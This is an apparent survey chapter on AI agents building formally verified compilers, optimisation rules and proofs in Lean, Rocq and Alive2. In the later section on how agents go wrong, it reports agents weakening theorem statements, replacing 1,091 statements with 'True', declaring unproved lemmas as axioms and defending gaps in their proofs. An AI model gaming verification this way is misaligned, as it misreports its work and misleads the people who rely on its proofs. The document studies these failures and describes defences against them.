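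One change made the theorem both stronger and easier to prove. A contract can call other contracts whose code is not available to the compiler. The agents first spent days trying to prove that the Yul program and its bytecode behave alike in every possible state of a specific model of this outside world. Paradigm's staff then suggested proving that the two behave alike however the outside world works, as long as the same call from either version gets the same reply. This theorem covers many more cases, but its proof doesn't involve the details of the outside world. Similarly, to prove that f(a + b) = f(b + a), it is enough to know that a + b = b + a, and expanding the definition of f would only make the proof longer.

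The theorem does not cover gas, the fee that users pay for each instruction, so a correctly compiled contract could still be too expensive to run. It guarantees soundness but not totality, so the compiler may reject some programs, and Paradigm uses tests to check that it accepts enough of them. Paradigm's *How it works* gives the example of a function that calls itself a number of times that depends on the input. The theorem guarantees that compiled code never overflows the stack, where the EVM keeps intermediate values, but no fixed limit on the stack can be proved for such a function. The compiler therefore rejects the program, and the programmer has to write a loop instead. This problem cannot arise in Axon, whose language has no user-defined procedures.

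Correct output could also be bulky. On Paradigm's tests, the backend at first produced almost three times as much bytecode as solc, the standard Solidity compiler. Paradigm then opened a public competition in which anyone may rewrite the compiler's internals, as long as they still prove the same theorem. Paradigm's *Beat a Formally Verified Compiler* shows that between 22 and 30 July 2026, competitors cut the total gas needed to install and run a private set of contracts by 33%, from 90.7 million to 60.8 million. Because the theorem was fixed, nobody had to review their code for correctness, but Paradigm warned that competitors might exploit gaps in the formal verification.

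The first half of Solidus, from Solidity to Yul, needs a formal semantics of Solidity. None existed, and in practice solc defined the language. Paradigm produced a semantics in Lean and invited the public to find errors in it. Paradigm's *About the Spec Hunt Challenge* explains the procedure. Contestants submit a Solidity program, and the system runs it in the Lean semantics and through solc on the EVM, then compares the returned values, error data, event logs and stored data. If the results differ, an agent corrects the semantics. Later programs that would have exposed the same error then show no difference, so each error counts only once.

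The leaderboard in Paradigm's *Break the Formal Semantics* shows 252 confirmed findings from the top ten contestants alone. Some were coverage gaps, where the semantics rejects a program that solc accepts, which would make a compiler less useful but not incorrect. Others were soundness gaps, where the semantics gives a wrong answer, and a compiler proved correct against the semantics would reproduce the error. The contest cannot find errors in solc itself, because it treats solc's behaviour as correct.

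### Auditing a theorem statement

Models sometimes satisfy a verifier without doing the task, so the evaluation in *AxDafny* (2026), which covers code that agents write in Dafny, includes checks for altered specifications and vacuous proofs. The Lean Language Reference likewise puts AI-written proofs that nobody has reviewed in the same category as deliberately misleading ones. The following checks apply to any theorem about a generator:

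1. Translate the statement and its definitions back into plain words. Look closely at brackets, at the order of "for every" and "there exists", and at subtraction, since 3 − 5 is 0 for Lean's natural numbers. Then try the specification on a few outputs that are clearly right and a few that are clearly wrong. It should reject all the wrong ones.
2. Find the hidden assumptions. List every condition that an input must meet, including conditions inside definitions such as "well formed", and check whether real inputs meet them. If some may not, have the program test the conditions before it relies on the theorem, as LeanPlan does.
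3. Make sure that the premises can be true together. Pechersky and Rute (2022), in a discussion on a Lean forum, show that a theorem with the premise 1 = 2 can conclude that 3 = 4, and that Lean's list of axioms shows nothing wrong. One realistic input that meets all the premises is enough to rule this out.
4. List the axioms with Lean's "#print axioms" command. Three standard ones, called propext, Classical.choice and Quot.sound, are harmless. Read any others as part of the specification, because a false axiom can make every theorem provable.
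5. Look for unproved placeholders. In Lean, the word "sorry" stands in for a missing proof. The editor can mark a theorem as proved even though an earlier result it depends on contains a "sorry", but the list of axioms then includes one called sorryAx.
6. Ask whether a generator that declines everything would satisfy the theorem. If so, add a totality theorem, or measure coverage on real inputs.
7. Write down what the statement does not mention, such as running time, rounding or the rules of the operating system, and test those things on the real machine.

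Agents sometimes weaken a theorem while trying to prove it, so the audited statement should be stored where the agent cannot change it. Paradigm rejects any entry to its competition that alters the files containing the theorem and its definitions. Lean has a tool called comparator for the same purpose. A person writes the statement in one file, and the model supplies its proof in another. According to Reservoir, Lean's package index, comparator checks that both files contain the same statement, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts it. These checks would not catch an error in the person's own statement.

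## Rules and analyses that a solver can prove without help

Some generators need no written proof. If the model writes each rule in a small, restricted language, an SMT solver can often prove the rule correct for all its inputs, or return an input on which the rule fails. This works well for peephole optimisations, which replace a few neighbouring instructions with more efficient ones. LLVM's collection of these, InstCombine, has more than 50,000 lines of C++, and compiler researchers have found such code especially prone to errors.

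### From one example to a rule

A peephole rule consists of a pattern, a replacement and a condition under which the replacement is correct. For example, a compiler can replace x × C with a cheaper shift of x's binary digits if C is a power of two. New rules usually start from a single missed case. Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Generalizing Peephole Optimizations*, give this one:

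((x XOR 173) AND 94) XOR 57 → (x AND 94) XOR 53

AND and XOR compare two numbers digit by digit in binary. AND gives 1 where both digits are 1, and XOR gives 1 where exactly one of them is. The replacement saves one operation, but only for code that contains exactly these constants. The general rule is:

((x XOR C1) AND C2) XOR C3 → (x AND C2) XOR C4, if C4 = (C1 AND C2) XOR C3

The arithmetic in the example is correct. In binary, 173 is 10101101 and 94 is 01011110. The only places where both have a 1 are those worth 8 and 4, so 173 AND 94 is 12. Then 12 XOR 57 is 00001100 XOR 00111001, which is 00110101, or 53.

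The proof rests on a distributive law:

(x XOR C1) AND C2 = (x AND C2) XOR (C1 AND C2)

Both sides have a 0 wherever C2 has a 0, and the XOR of the digits of x and C1 wherever C2 has a 1. XORing both sides with C3 and combining the constants into C4 gives the rule.

A solver can find such a proof automatically by treating C1, C2 and C3 as unknowns alongside x, and a single answer covers every combination of the four values. There are about 4.3 billion combinations for 8-bit numbers and 2²⁵⁶ for 64-bit numbers, which is too many to try one by one.

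### Widening a rule in four stages

Liao and colleagues' tool, LPG, has a language model propose general rules and uses other programs to check them. An LLVM maintainer had written of one of its test cases, "I don't know how to generalize this specific fold." The code in that case takes a 64-bit number V between 0 and 63, negates it, shifts the result right by 8 places and combines the shifted and unshifted versions with OR, which gives 1 where either digit is 1. The outcome is 0 if V is 0 and 64 ones otherwise, so a simple test of whether V is 0 can replace most of the code.

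For any V from 1 to 63, −V begins with 58 ones, and only its last six digits vary. The shift moves some of the ones over those six digits, and OR then sets all six to one. Any shift from 6 to 58 places would work.

LPG reached the general rule in four stages:

1. It replaced the constants with symbols. The 63 became C1, which must consist of a block of ones in binary (63 is 111111). The 8 became C2, which must lie between the number of ones in C1 and 32.
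2. It loosened the structure. The original code obtained V from the last six digits of −x. The new rule accepts any V from 0 to C1, however the program computed it.
3. It relaxed the conditions. It dropped a redundant one, raised the limit on the shift from 32 to 64 minus the number of ones in C1 (58 in the example), and removed markers stating that a subtraction cannot overflow.
4. It replaced the 64-bit width with an arbitrary width W.

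Each candidate must have valid syntax, pass Alive2 and need fewer elementary processor steps, as estimated by an LLVM tool. In the first stage, LPG sends error messages and counterexamples back to the model so it can try again. Later stages have no such feedback, and LPG keeps a change only if it passes. When LPG weakens a condition, it also uses Alive2 to confirm that the new condition admits more inputs. Liao and colleagues posted the finished rule in the discussion of the original report, where an LLVM maintainer confirmed it was correct and general.

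With Gemini 3 Pro as its model, LPG generalised 90 of 102 optimisations from LLVM's issue tracker:

| Kind of optimisation | LPG | Hydra |
|---|---|---|
| Integer | 74 of 81 | 35 of 81 |
| Floating-point | 12 of 16 | not supported |
| Memory | 4 of 5 | not supported |

Hydra, an earlier tool, searches systematically for general rules without a language model. LPG succeeded in all 35 cases that Hydra solved. LPG's rule was strictly more general in 22 of them, and Hydra's in two. In one case, the original code tested whether 16 AND (2 shifted left by x places) is nonzero, which is true only when x is 3. Hydra replaced the constants with symbols but kept the 3, so its rule applies only when one constant is eight times the other. LPG's rule calculates the right value of x for any two powers of two.

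Memorised answers are unlikely to explain the result, because LPG solved 54 of the 62 cases reported after the model's training data ended. Reasoning before answering made a large difference. On the same 62 cases, the reasoning version of the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved 53 and the ordinary version solved 33.

LPG failed more often on floating-point optimisations (4 of 16) than on integer ones (7 of 81). Ordinary algebra doesn't always hold in floating-point arithmetic. For example, 2x + C = 0 should mean that x = −C/2, but if C is the smallest positive number the computer can store, C/2 rounds to zero. LPG's rule for this case therefore requires that doubling −C/2 gives back −C, and it also excludes infinite values.

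### Which widths the proof covers

Alive2 is a bounded checker, but its limit on loop repetitions does not affect peephole rules, which have no loops. LLVM code must state a definite width for its numbers, such as 8 or 32 bits, and Alive2 cannot check a rule for an unspecified width W. LPG therefore checks each width up to 64 bits separately. If the rule holds only at some widths, the model proposes a condition that selects them, such as W ≤ 8. For floating-point rules, LPG tries 16-, 32- and 64-bit formats.

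The 64 separate proofs do not prove a rule for every width. For example, a rule that replaces "double x 64 times" with 0 is correct at every width from 1 to 64, because computer arithmetic drops any digits that don't fit. It is wrong at 65 bits, where doubling 1 that many times gives 2⁶⁴, which fits. A realistic rule is unlikely to fail in this way, but LLVM allows integers wider than 64 bits, which the checks do not cover. The proof from the distributive law covers every width because it treats each digit separately, however many there are.

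Limits on solver time can narrow the guarantee further. If Alive2 times out while checking a rule from the first stage, LPG halves the widths and tries again. It accepts the rule if the smaller version passes, but the proof then covers only that version. In the last stage, LPG extended 78 of its 90 rules to other widths or formats, and the other 12 remained limited to particular ones. A generator can keep its guarantee by applying each rule only at the widths the solver has checked.

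### Rules that are correct but too narrow

LPG's rules are formulas, and someone still has to write them into InstCombine in C++. The solver's proof does not cover that code. Xu and colleagues studied this step with PeepholeBench, a set of 19 changes that LLVM's developers had made after reports of missed optimisations. Four models attempted each change three times. Because LLVM's own tests cover few unusual cases, Xu and colleagues altered constants, operators and types in them to produce 18,673 further test programs. Alive2 and a cost estimate then showed whether the results were valid, meaning correct and no slower than the original, and whether they were faster:

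| Author of the change | Valid results | Faster results |
|---|---|---|
| LLVM's developers | 98.4% | 16.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.7% | 16.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.5% | 9.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 9.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 97.5% | 8.8% |

The most common fault was a rule that was too narrow, which affected 9 to 13 of the 19 changes, depending on the model. Sonnet 4.6 never produced a wrong result, but it sped up only about half as many programs as the developers did. Newer models have since replaced all four, so the pattern is more informative than the percentages. Altered test programs of this kind are also an easy way to measure coverage, since a rule that is too narrow leaves many of them unchanged.

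The agents sometimes found speedups that the developers' changes had missed. Gemini 3 Flash did so for 3.7% of the test programs.

Even if every rule is correct, a rule can make code slower, or the optimiser may fail to finish. For example, the rule that tests whether x is 2 instead of shifting 4 right by x places normally makes the shift unnecessary. But if another part of the program uses the shifted number, the compiler has to keep the shift and gains nothing. Of the 288 invalid results from the developers' own changes, 287 were slowdowns, one came from the optimiser failing to finish, and none was incorrect.

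The other fault is that rules can undo each other. One agent added a rule that turned (y + a) + 8148 into y + (a + 8148). An existing rule turned it back, and the compiler never finished. Proving each rule separately is enough for correctness, because any finite series of correct steps preserves what a program does. Showing that the series ends requires a separate argument, for example that every rule reduces the number of instructions.

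### Comparison with direct rewriting

A model can also rewrite each piece of code itself and leave the checking to Alive2. *LLM-VeriOpt* trained a small model by rewarding rewrites that Alive2 could prove correct, and 90% of the model's outputs were verifiably correct. Its code ran 2.3 times as fast as unoptimised code, about as fast as code optimised by InstCombine. The model did better than InstCombine in 20% of cases, so it found improvements that InstCombine's handwritten rules lacked.

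*Verified Learning for Compiler Optimization* (2026) describes a similar system that asks the model for another version when Alive2 rejects the first. The model learned to imitate Wyvern, a conventional optimiser that postpones computations until the program needs their results. It produced correct code more consistently than the same model without this training, but did not outperform Wyvern.

The two methods differ mainly in how much work they need after the first success. Direct rewriting needs a call to the model and a call to the solver for every new fragment, and some fragments will time out or fail. A rule needs up to 64 solver calls when someone adds it, but afterwards the compiler only has to match a pattern and calculate a few constants. When Alive2 approves a direct rewrite that no existing rule covers, a tool like LPG can use it as the starting point for a new rule.

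### Rules for program analysers

Many optimisations depend on facts about a program, such as that a certain number always lies between 0 and 63. Analysers find such facts by abstract interpretation, which tracks a description of many possible values, such as a range, through the program instead of a single value. For every operation, the analyser needs an abstract transformer, a rule that turns descriptions of the inputs into a description of the output. For example, the transformer for "maximum" turns the ranges 2 to 5 and 3 to 4 into the range 3 to 5.

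A transformer is sound if its description never leaves out a possible result:

for all z: F(γ(z)) ⊆ γ(F#(z))

Here z is a description, γ(z) is the set of values that fit it, F applies the real operation to each of these values, and F# is the transformer. The transformer is sound if every result the operation can produce from these values fits the description it returns. A transformer that always returns "any value is possible" is sound but useless. Useful transformers are also precise, meaning their descriptions include few values that cannot occur.

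Peng, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) note in *Nice to Meet You* that unsound handwritten transformers have caused both LLVM and GCC to produce wrong code. They generated transformers for integer operations by random search, without a language model, and had the solver Z3 check each one at every width from 1 to 64 bits. If Z3 ran out of time, they discarded the candidate, which is safer than falling back to smaller widths, as LPG does.

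Their method can also combine proved transformers. If two sound transformers give different ranges, the true result must lie in both, so the analyser can use the overlap without a new proof. For the remainder after division, the search produced nine small transformers. One uses a fact that LLVM's handwritten version lacks: if the number being divided is certainly smaller than the divisor, the remainder is that number. On 8-bit test inputs, LLVM's transformer gave the most precise possible answer 52.7% of the time, the new one 59.0%, and the two together 70.6%.

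In *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters*, Gu, Singh and Singh (2025) had language models write transformers for analysers of neural networks. Such an analyser can prove that small changes to an image will not alter a network's answer. The models wrote in ConstraintFlow, a small language for this purpose. Its checking tool, ProveSound, uses Z3 either to prove a transformer sound for every possible description or to find a counterexample.

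One of the operations was HardSigmoid, which returns 0 for inputs up to −3, 1 for inputs from 3 upwards, and x/6 + 1/2 in between. The analyser bounds its output with two constants and two straight lines, one below the function and one above. For input ranges extending below −3 and above 3, a candidate from Llama 4 Maverick used the same line for both the lower and upper bounds. For inputs from −4 to 4, this line is x/8 + 1/2. At x = 3 it allows only 0.875, but the true output is 1. A sound choice for this range would be (x + 3)/7 as the lower line and (x + 4)/7 as the upper.

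To guide the next attempt, Gu and colleagues measured how wrong a candidate was. They sampled inputs from the ranges in Z3's counterexamples and calculated how far the true outputs lay outside the bounds. They weighted errors more heavily where the function is steeper, and used the largest weighted error as the candidate's score. For the range from −4 to 4, the largest error was 0.125 and its weight was about 0.114, giving a score of 0.014. Wider ranges raised the candidate's score to 0.023. The next prompt included the best candidate so far, its score and the counterexamples.

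Gu and colleagues prove that this process reaches a sound transformer if every step lowers the cost by at least a fixed amount. They set the amount at 0.0001, so a candidate with a cost of 0.023 would need at most 230 steps. A language model isn't guaranteed to keep lowering the cost by that much, so the search also stops after a maximum number of attempts.

GPT-5 found a sound transformer for HardSigmoid without counterexamples, while GPT-4o needed a few rounds of feedback and Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4 needed many more. When Gu and colleagues withheld the cost function from Llama 4 Maverick, most of its transformers were unsound. GPT-5 did need feedback for harder functions such as GELU, which many language models use.

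Soundness does not ensure that a transformer is useful, so Gu and colleagues also tested how many images an analyser could certify with GPT-5's transformers. The share is out of the images that the network classified correctly, and it varied widely between networks:

| Operation | Soundness check | Images certified | Handwritten version |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Z3 | 53–100% | same result |
| HardTanh | Z3 | 18–95% | same result |
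| ReLU6 | Z3 | 31–100% | none |
| HardSigmoid | Z3 | 13–100% | none |
| HardSwish | Z3 | 12–27% | none |
| GELU | by hand | 46–100% | none |
| ELU | by hand | 14% (one network) | none |

The GELU and ELU transformers had to be checked by hand because they involve functions that Z3 cannot handle, such as exponentials. These checks missed an error in the published GELU transformer. GELU falls slightly before it rises, but the transformer's description treats it as always increasing, and so takes its values at the two ends of the input range as the limits of the output. For inputs from −2 to 1, this gives limits of about −0.05 and 0.84, but GELU(−0.75) is about −0.17. If the analyser used these limits, some of the GELU certificates may be wrong.

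### What a restricted language leaves out

A proof assistant's kernel rechecks every step of a proof, but users of an automatic solver normally trust its verdict and the software that translates each rule into a formula. Peng and colleagues had to fix several errors in the translation they used. The trusted base therefore includes Alive2, Z3 and the C++ code that applies the rules.

The greater limitation is what the rules can express. A peephole rule describes a fixed number of instructions, so it cannot turn a loop that adds the numbers from 1 to n into the formula n(n + 1)/2. Such rules cannot even express a simplifier for sums of any length, because it has to call itself on the parts of each sum. Proving that simplifier correct requires induction, which shows that if it handles the parts correctly, it handles the whole correctly. SMT solvers rarely find such arguments without help, so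 a person or a model has to supply them in a proof assistant.

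## Compiler passes proved in a proof assistant

A compiler works in passes, each of which turns one version of a whole program into another. Programs can be any size and run for any number of steps, so a proof about a pass usually needs induction over both the program's structure and the length of its run.

### A simulation proof for constant folding

Constant folding is a pass that does whatever arithmetic it can before the program runs. Take a small language with these expressions:

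e ::= n | x | e₁ + e₂ | e₁ × e₂

In words, an expression is a whole number, a variable, a sum or a product. A store s gives every variable a value, and val(e, s) is the value of e in that store:

val(n, s) = n

val(x, s) = s(x)

val(e₁ + e₂, s) = val(e₁, s) + val(e₂, s)

val(e₁ × e₂, s) = val(e₁, s) × val(e₂, s)

A program is a list of commands. A command is either an assignment, such as total := total + 2 × 5, or a loop "while e do q", which repeats the commands q until e is 0.

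The pass, which we call fold, handles numbers, variables and sums as the earlier toy simplifier does. For a product, it folds the two factors to get a and b. If both are numbers, it multiplies them. If either is 0, it returns 0, and otherwise it returns a × b. In a program, it folds every expression and changes nothing else, so the assignment above becomes total := total + 10.

The first half of the proof is a lemma about expressions:

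for all e, s: val(fold(e), s) = val(e, s)

The proof is the same induction as for the simplifier, with products as the only new case. If the first factor of a product e₁ × e₂ folds to 0, then by the induction hypothesis e₁ also had the value 0 before folding. The product therefore has the value 0 × val(e₂, s) = 0, which is what fold returns. This step is valid because evaluating e₂ cannot fail in this language. If the language had division, e₂ might divide by zero, and fold would remove an error that the original program reports.

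The second half is about running programs. The state of a run is a pair (p, s), where p is the list of commands still to run and s is the store. An assignment takes one step, and so does each test of a loop's condition:

(while e do q; p, s) → (q; while e do q; p, s), if val(e, s) ≠ 0

(while e do q; p, s) → (p, s), if val(e, s) = 0

The theorem compares single steps:

for all p, s, p′, s′: (p, s) → (p′, s′) ⟹ (fold(p), s) → (fold(p′), s′)

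In words, whenever the original program takes a step, the folded program takes the corresponding step, and their stores remain the same. Suppose the original program is about to run the loop while e do q, followed by p, with store s, and e is not 0. By the lemma, fold(e) is not 0 either, so the folded program also enters the loop. Its next state is (fold(q); while fold(e) do fold(q); fold(p), s), which is the folded version of the original program's next state.

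Induction on the number of steps extends this to whole runs, so either both programs finish with the same values or both run forever. This is called a simulation proof because the new program imitates the old one step by step. Proofs for real compilers have many more cases, and one step of the source program may correspond to several steps of the compiled one. Rinard considers simulation proofs a good fit for coding agents because the proofs are largely straightforward inductions with a case for each construct in the language.

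### Naming every intermediate result

Some passes need a subtler argument. CertiRocq, the compiler for which an agent wrote a long proof in four days, translates programs written in Rocq into C and WebAssembly. Paraskevopoulou (2026), in *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, describes that proof. It covers a pass that puts programs into administrative normal form (ANF), in which every intermediate result has a name. For example, f(g(x)) becomes:

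let a = g(x) in let b = f(a) in return b

A related pass produces code in continuation-passing style (CPS), in which each function takes an extra argument, the continuation, that specifies what to do with its result. A plain simulation proof does not work for this pass. Paraskevopoulou and Grover proved the pass correct by hand in 2021, which took several months.

To see why, suppose a program applies a function v to an argument e that it has not finished evaluating. Leaving out the continuation, the compiled code looks roughly like this:

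H(v), where H(m) = "evaluate e, name the result n, then call m(n)"

The pass added the helper H, and nothing in the source program corresponds to it. Now the source program takes a step that turns e into e′. The compiled program calls the helper, takes the matching step and arrives at:

"evaluate e′, name the result n, then call v(n)"

A simulation would require the compiled program to reach the compiled form of v applied to e′. That form is H′(v), where H′ is the helper for e′ and has not yet been called. The compiled program is already past its own helper call and cannot run backwards. The pass also invents names for new variables, so compiling e′ afresh may produce different names from those in the running program.

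Paraskevopoulou and Grover solved both problems by asking for less. The compiled program need not reach H′(v), as long as the two are related. One program is related to another if, whenever the first produces a result, the second can produce a related one. Two pieces of data are related if they have the same form and related parts. Two functions are related if they give related results for related arguments. A program before a helper call is related to the program after it, and the reverse is also true, so the proof can go forwards through one helper and backwards through the other:

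H(v) ~ "evaluate e, …, call v(n)" ~ "evaluate e′, …, call v(n)" ~ H′(v)

Functions can take other functions as arguments, so this definition risks being circular. To avoid that, each use of it has a counter that decreases with every function call. The result is called a step-indexed logical relation.

The ANF proof uses the same relation. The pass turns each expression e into a series of definitions C and a name x for the result. The theorem is roughly that if e has the value v, then for every possible remainder r of the program, running C and then r is related to running r with x already set to the compiled version of v. The theorem has to cover every remainder because the induction uses it with two different ones. To compile "let y = e₁ in e₂", the pass puts the definitions C₁ for e₁ before the definitions C₂ for e₂. The proof then applies the assumption about e₂ with the remainder r, and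 the assumption about e₁ with the longer remainder "C₂, then r". The agent's first version of the theorem was about r alone, which does not allow the second use, and the agent corrected it after Paraskevopoulou pointed out the flaw.

The agent was Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6. Paraskevopoulou first asked it to complete an abandoned proof of about 1,200 lines, but it soon began repeating similar failed attempts. Starting again with the CPS proof as a template worked much better. The agent sketched the 13 cases of the main theorem, leaving gaps with notes on what remained to be proved, and then filled in the gaps. It sometimes worked unattended for hours.

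In the published version, Paraskevopoulou reports that the new proof is about 6,000 lines long and took 94.5 hours, compared with 4,200 lines for the CPS pass. The preprint's breakdown adds up to 7,783 lines for the new proof and 5,294 for the CPS proof. By either count the new proof is more than 40% longer, partly because the agent wrote more verbosely than a person would.

Paraskevopoulou chose which case to tackle next. In the few cases where the agent got stuck, she explained the reasoning in plain language. The file that should have been easiest caused the most trouble. The agent copied the whole of its CPS counterpart and fixed the errors one by one, until Paraskevopoulou corrected two commands near the end by hand.

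Comparing four days with several months overstates the agent's advantage, because the earlier proof also required inventing the technique, and Paraskevopoulou did not record how long she spent supervising the agent. But she had tried to prove the ANF pass by hand and had set it aside because of its complexity. The experiment is good evidence that an agent can adapt a known technique to a related pass. The theorem covered only programs that finish. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* reports that agents later extended it to programs that run for ever and to a richer source language. GPT-5.4 was considerably better at this than Opus 4.6.

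### An interpreter built without supervision

In *Trustworthy Software Project Generation*, Fang and Xiong (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.7 work without a human guide to build an interpreter for the 47 basic instructions of RISC-V, an open processor design. The interpreter executes machine instructions on a simulated processor. Like a compiler pass, it must handle every possible program correctly.

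The agents received the description of each instruction from the RISC-V manual. They wrote definitions, specifications and proofs in Rocq, and a separate tool converted the definitions into C++. The agents finished within the 30-minute limit, using about 21 million tokens. The Rocq code has 1,859 lines, of which 922 state and prove properties. The tool produced 2,848 lines of C++, and another 88 unproved lines handle input and output.

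Fang and Xiong then tested the finished program, which passed all 265 tests that a language model had written for the 47 instructions. They also ran it for 12 hours under a fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program large numbers of altered inputs. None of the 98.2 million inputs made the interpreter crash or hang, although a fuzzer used this way would not detect a wrong answer.

Nobody reviewed the specifications, and at least one is weaker than it looks. The instruction JALR adds a 12-bit offset to the number in a register, sets the last binary digit of the sum to 0 and jumps to that address. The agents wrote helper functions for these operations and used them both in the interpreter and in the specification of the new address. If the helper for offsets wrongly read −1 as 4,095, which has the same twelve binary digits, the interpreter and the specification would both give the same wrong address,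 and the theorem would still hold. The agents' other theorems about JALR are more informative. For example, they proved that the last binary digit of the address is always 0 and that the instruction leaves memory unchanged.

Using Dafny instead of Rocq, the agents wrote 2,070 lines but did not complete the verification in 30 minutes. Dafny relies on an SMT solver, and when the solver timed out, the agents had no indication of what was missing. Rocq shows the remaining goal after a failed step. Fang and Xiong ran each version only once, so their evidence is thin, but Paraskevopoulou's experience supports this explanation. In that project, Claude Code could not see the open goals interactively and had to recompile after each repair, which took much of its time.

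Agents have also built small compilers with little help. *Lean for AI, AI for Lean* (de Moura, 2026) describes how ten agents produced a small language with five proved optimisations in a weekend. The project has 52 theorems and about 7,400 lines of Lean, and de Moura wrote none of the code. When one agent got stuck, de Moura told it to read the documentation for "grind", one of Lean's automatic proof tools, and it recovered.

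### New passes for CompCert

By autumn 2026, agents could add passes to a mature compiler. In *CompCert4Lean*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had agents translate the core of Leroy's CompCert, with all its proofs, from Rocq to Lean in about six weeks. The one expert who directed the work sent the agents 1,071 messages and suggested how to solve a technical problem in only three of them.

Wang and colleagues then gave GPT-6 Astra 24 hours of working time to make the programs CompCert compiles run faster while keeping the compiler's overall correctness theorem proved. Without further human input, the model designed and wrote three new passes and proved them correct.

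One of them reorders neighbouring instructions. For example, it can change

a := x + 1; b := y + 2

into

b := y + 2; a := x + 1

After one step, the original program has updated a and the new one has updated b, so their stores differ and the simple simulation used for constant folding fails. The model's proof therefore also covers states in which each program has executed only one of the two instructions, and it tracks which one. The stores agree again after the second step because the instructions write to different registers and neither uses the other's result.

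Jumps are also a problem, because another part of the program might jump straight to b := y + 2 and, in the new order, go on to execute a := x + 1 as well. The pass avoids this by putting the reordered pair in a separate block and leaving the old entry point in place.

The other two passes copy code. Loop unrolling copies the body of a loop so that other passes can optimise several repetitions together. Path splitting gives each side of a branch its own copy of the code that follows. If one side sets x to 1 and the other sets it to 2, constant folding can then use the known value of x in each copy, which it could not do in shared code.

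The model wrote one proof for both copying passes. The proof shows that the new program behaves like the original no matter which copies its jumps lead to. The rules that decide what to copy are outside the proof, so a developer can adjust them without redoing it. Separating these rules from the proof is useful in any generator whose choices affect speed but not correctness.

Compared with the original CompCert, the improved Lean version reduced running time by 11.7% on 29 small test programs and by 6.9% on ten inputs from SPEC, a standard set of benchmarks. When the same model spent 24 hours on the Rocq version, it achieved reductions of 2.3% and 2.2% and added no new passes. DeepSeek 4.1 Flash and Kimi K3.1 made smaller changes to both versions and added no proved passes. Each model had only one attempt per version, so chance may explain part of the difference. The models also tuned their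 changes on the programs used to measure the gains, so the gains on other programs may be smaller.

### How agents go wrong while proving

The kernel rejects incorrect proofs, so an agent that cannot find a correct one either keeps trying or changes the task. Rinard recorded both behaviors during the 34-day development of Axon, and later projects had similar problems.

Sometimes the agent kept trying to prove a theorem that was false or very hard. Adding a check elsewhere in the compiler often solved this by making the theorem true or easy to prove. For example, one proof required that writing to one register leave all others unchanged. This was sometimes false, because an integer register and a boolean register with different names could be the same physical register. The proof succeeded once Axon checked that different names referred to different registers.

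Sometimes the theorem statement itself needs correcting. In the CompCert translation, a theorem about floating-point numbers had lost two assumptions about the number format. The agents found a format for which the theorem failed, and the kernel confirmed the counterexample. Wang and colleagues allow a statement to be changed if there is a counterexample, but not just because an agent has failed to prove it.

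When the theorem was true but the agent persisted with a poor strategy, Rinard asked it to explain the difficulty and looked for gaps in the explanation that might suggest another approach. In later projects, Rinard agreed on a complete plan with the agent at the start and kept the plan up to date, and the work tended to go more smoothly.

Axon's agent also weakened the conclusions of theorems to make them easier to prove. Paraskevopoulou describes one case. To cover programs that run forever, the CPS proof gives each run a limited number of steps, called fuel. It shows that if the source program runs out with a given amount of fuel, the compiled program also runs out with some amount that is at least as large. This fails for ANF, because compiled programs can take fewer steps. For example, applying one variable to another takes three steps in the source language and two after compilation.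 The agent dropped the requirement that the amount be at least as large and set the compiled program's fuel to zero, which made that part of the proof trivial.

Paraskevopoulou discovered the change while proving the top-level theorem. Later proofs often expose a weakened lemma because they rely on it. No later proof relies on the top-level theorem, so its statement needs the most protection. Spiwack (2026), in *Are we formal proofs yet?*, recommends keeping important statements visually separate from the proofs, because a reader can easily miss one changed line among thousands.

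Large projects need a more systematic check. When Wang and colleagues first audited their translation of CompCert, they found that agents had replaced 1,091 theorem statements with "True". Lean had accepted the code because "True" is a valid statement with a trivial proof. Other agents then compared the translation with the Rocq original in repeated rounds of review. This stage used about 59% of the project's recorded tokens. Once the statements were final, the system accepted a proof only if its statement exactly matched the final version.

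Adding an assumption to a theorem is another way to make it easier to prove. If the theorem is a lemma, any proof that uses it must first establish the assumption, which usually exposes the problem. An axiom is more dangerous because later proofs can use it without proving it. Spiwack's agent declared lemmas as axioms when it should have proved them, while building a small solver for logical formulas in Rocq. Wang and colleagues prevented this by rejecting any proof that depended on axioms other than Lean's three standard ones.

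Axon's agent left gaps in proofs and argued that they were acceptable. Rinard thinks clearer instructions might have made it more persistent. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan (2026) runs the agent inside a program that accepts a proof only if the proof assistant's kernel accepts it and it has no gaps. With this setup, an agent proved all 318 lemmas in one collection, while earlier language-model provers had proved barely one in eight of them.

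Gaps in a proof are useful while work is in progress, as long as the agent does not decide which ones may remain. Wang and colleagues kept a list of 4,908 statements to prove. Agents received up to four statements at a time, with a limited number of attempts, and then tried each remaining one separately. When the expert stopped this automatic stage, 471 statements were left. Agents proved these with guidance from the expert, who mainly chose which files to work on and allowed more time.

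## Decision procedures and proof tactics

Proofs contain many routine steps, such as showing that b + (a + c) equals (c + b) + a, and proof assistants come with programs that handle them. These programs are also generators, which take a statement and output a proof or a verdict. A tactic writes a proof each time and the kernel checks it, so the tactic needs no proof. A decision procedure can instead have a single proof that its verdicts are always right, after which the kernel only has to run it. Only the proved decision procedure is a case of one-time verification, although people call both "automation".

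### Tactics, which the kernel checks on every run

*Metatheory and Reflection in Theorem Proving* (Harrison, 1995) describes how LCF, a prover from the 1970s, and its descendant HOL guard against faulty proof programs. A theorem in these systems is a special type of data that only a few basic functions can create, one for each rule of logic. HOL has eight such rules. Users can write any program on top of these functions. A faulty program may fail or run forever, but it can't produce a false theorem, because it can create theorems only by calling them. In Rocq and Lean, a tactic instead builds a proof object, which the kernel then checks.

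A language model can therefore write tactics without proving anything about them. *A Learning Method for Symbolic Systems Using Large Language Models* (Fang, Yao and Xiong, 2026) presents LLM2Ltac, a tool that gave a model the proofs of 11,725 theorems from Rocq's standard library. For each proof, the model explained every step, described a general strategy in words and then wrote the strategy as a tactic.

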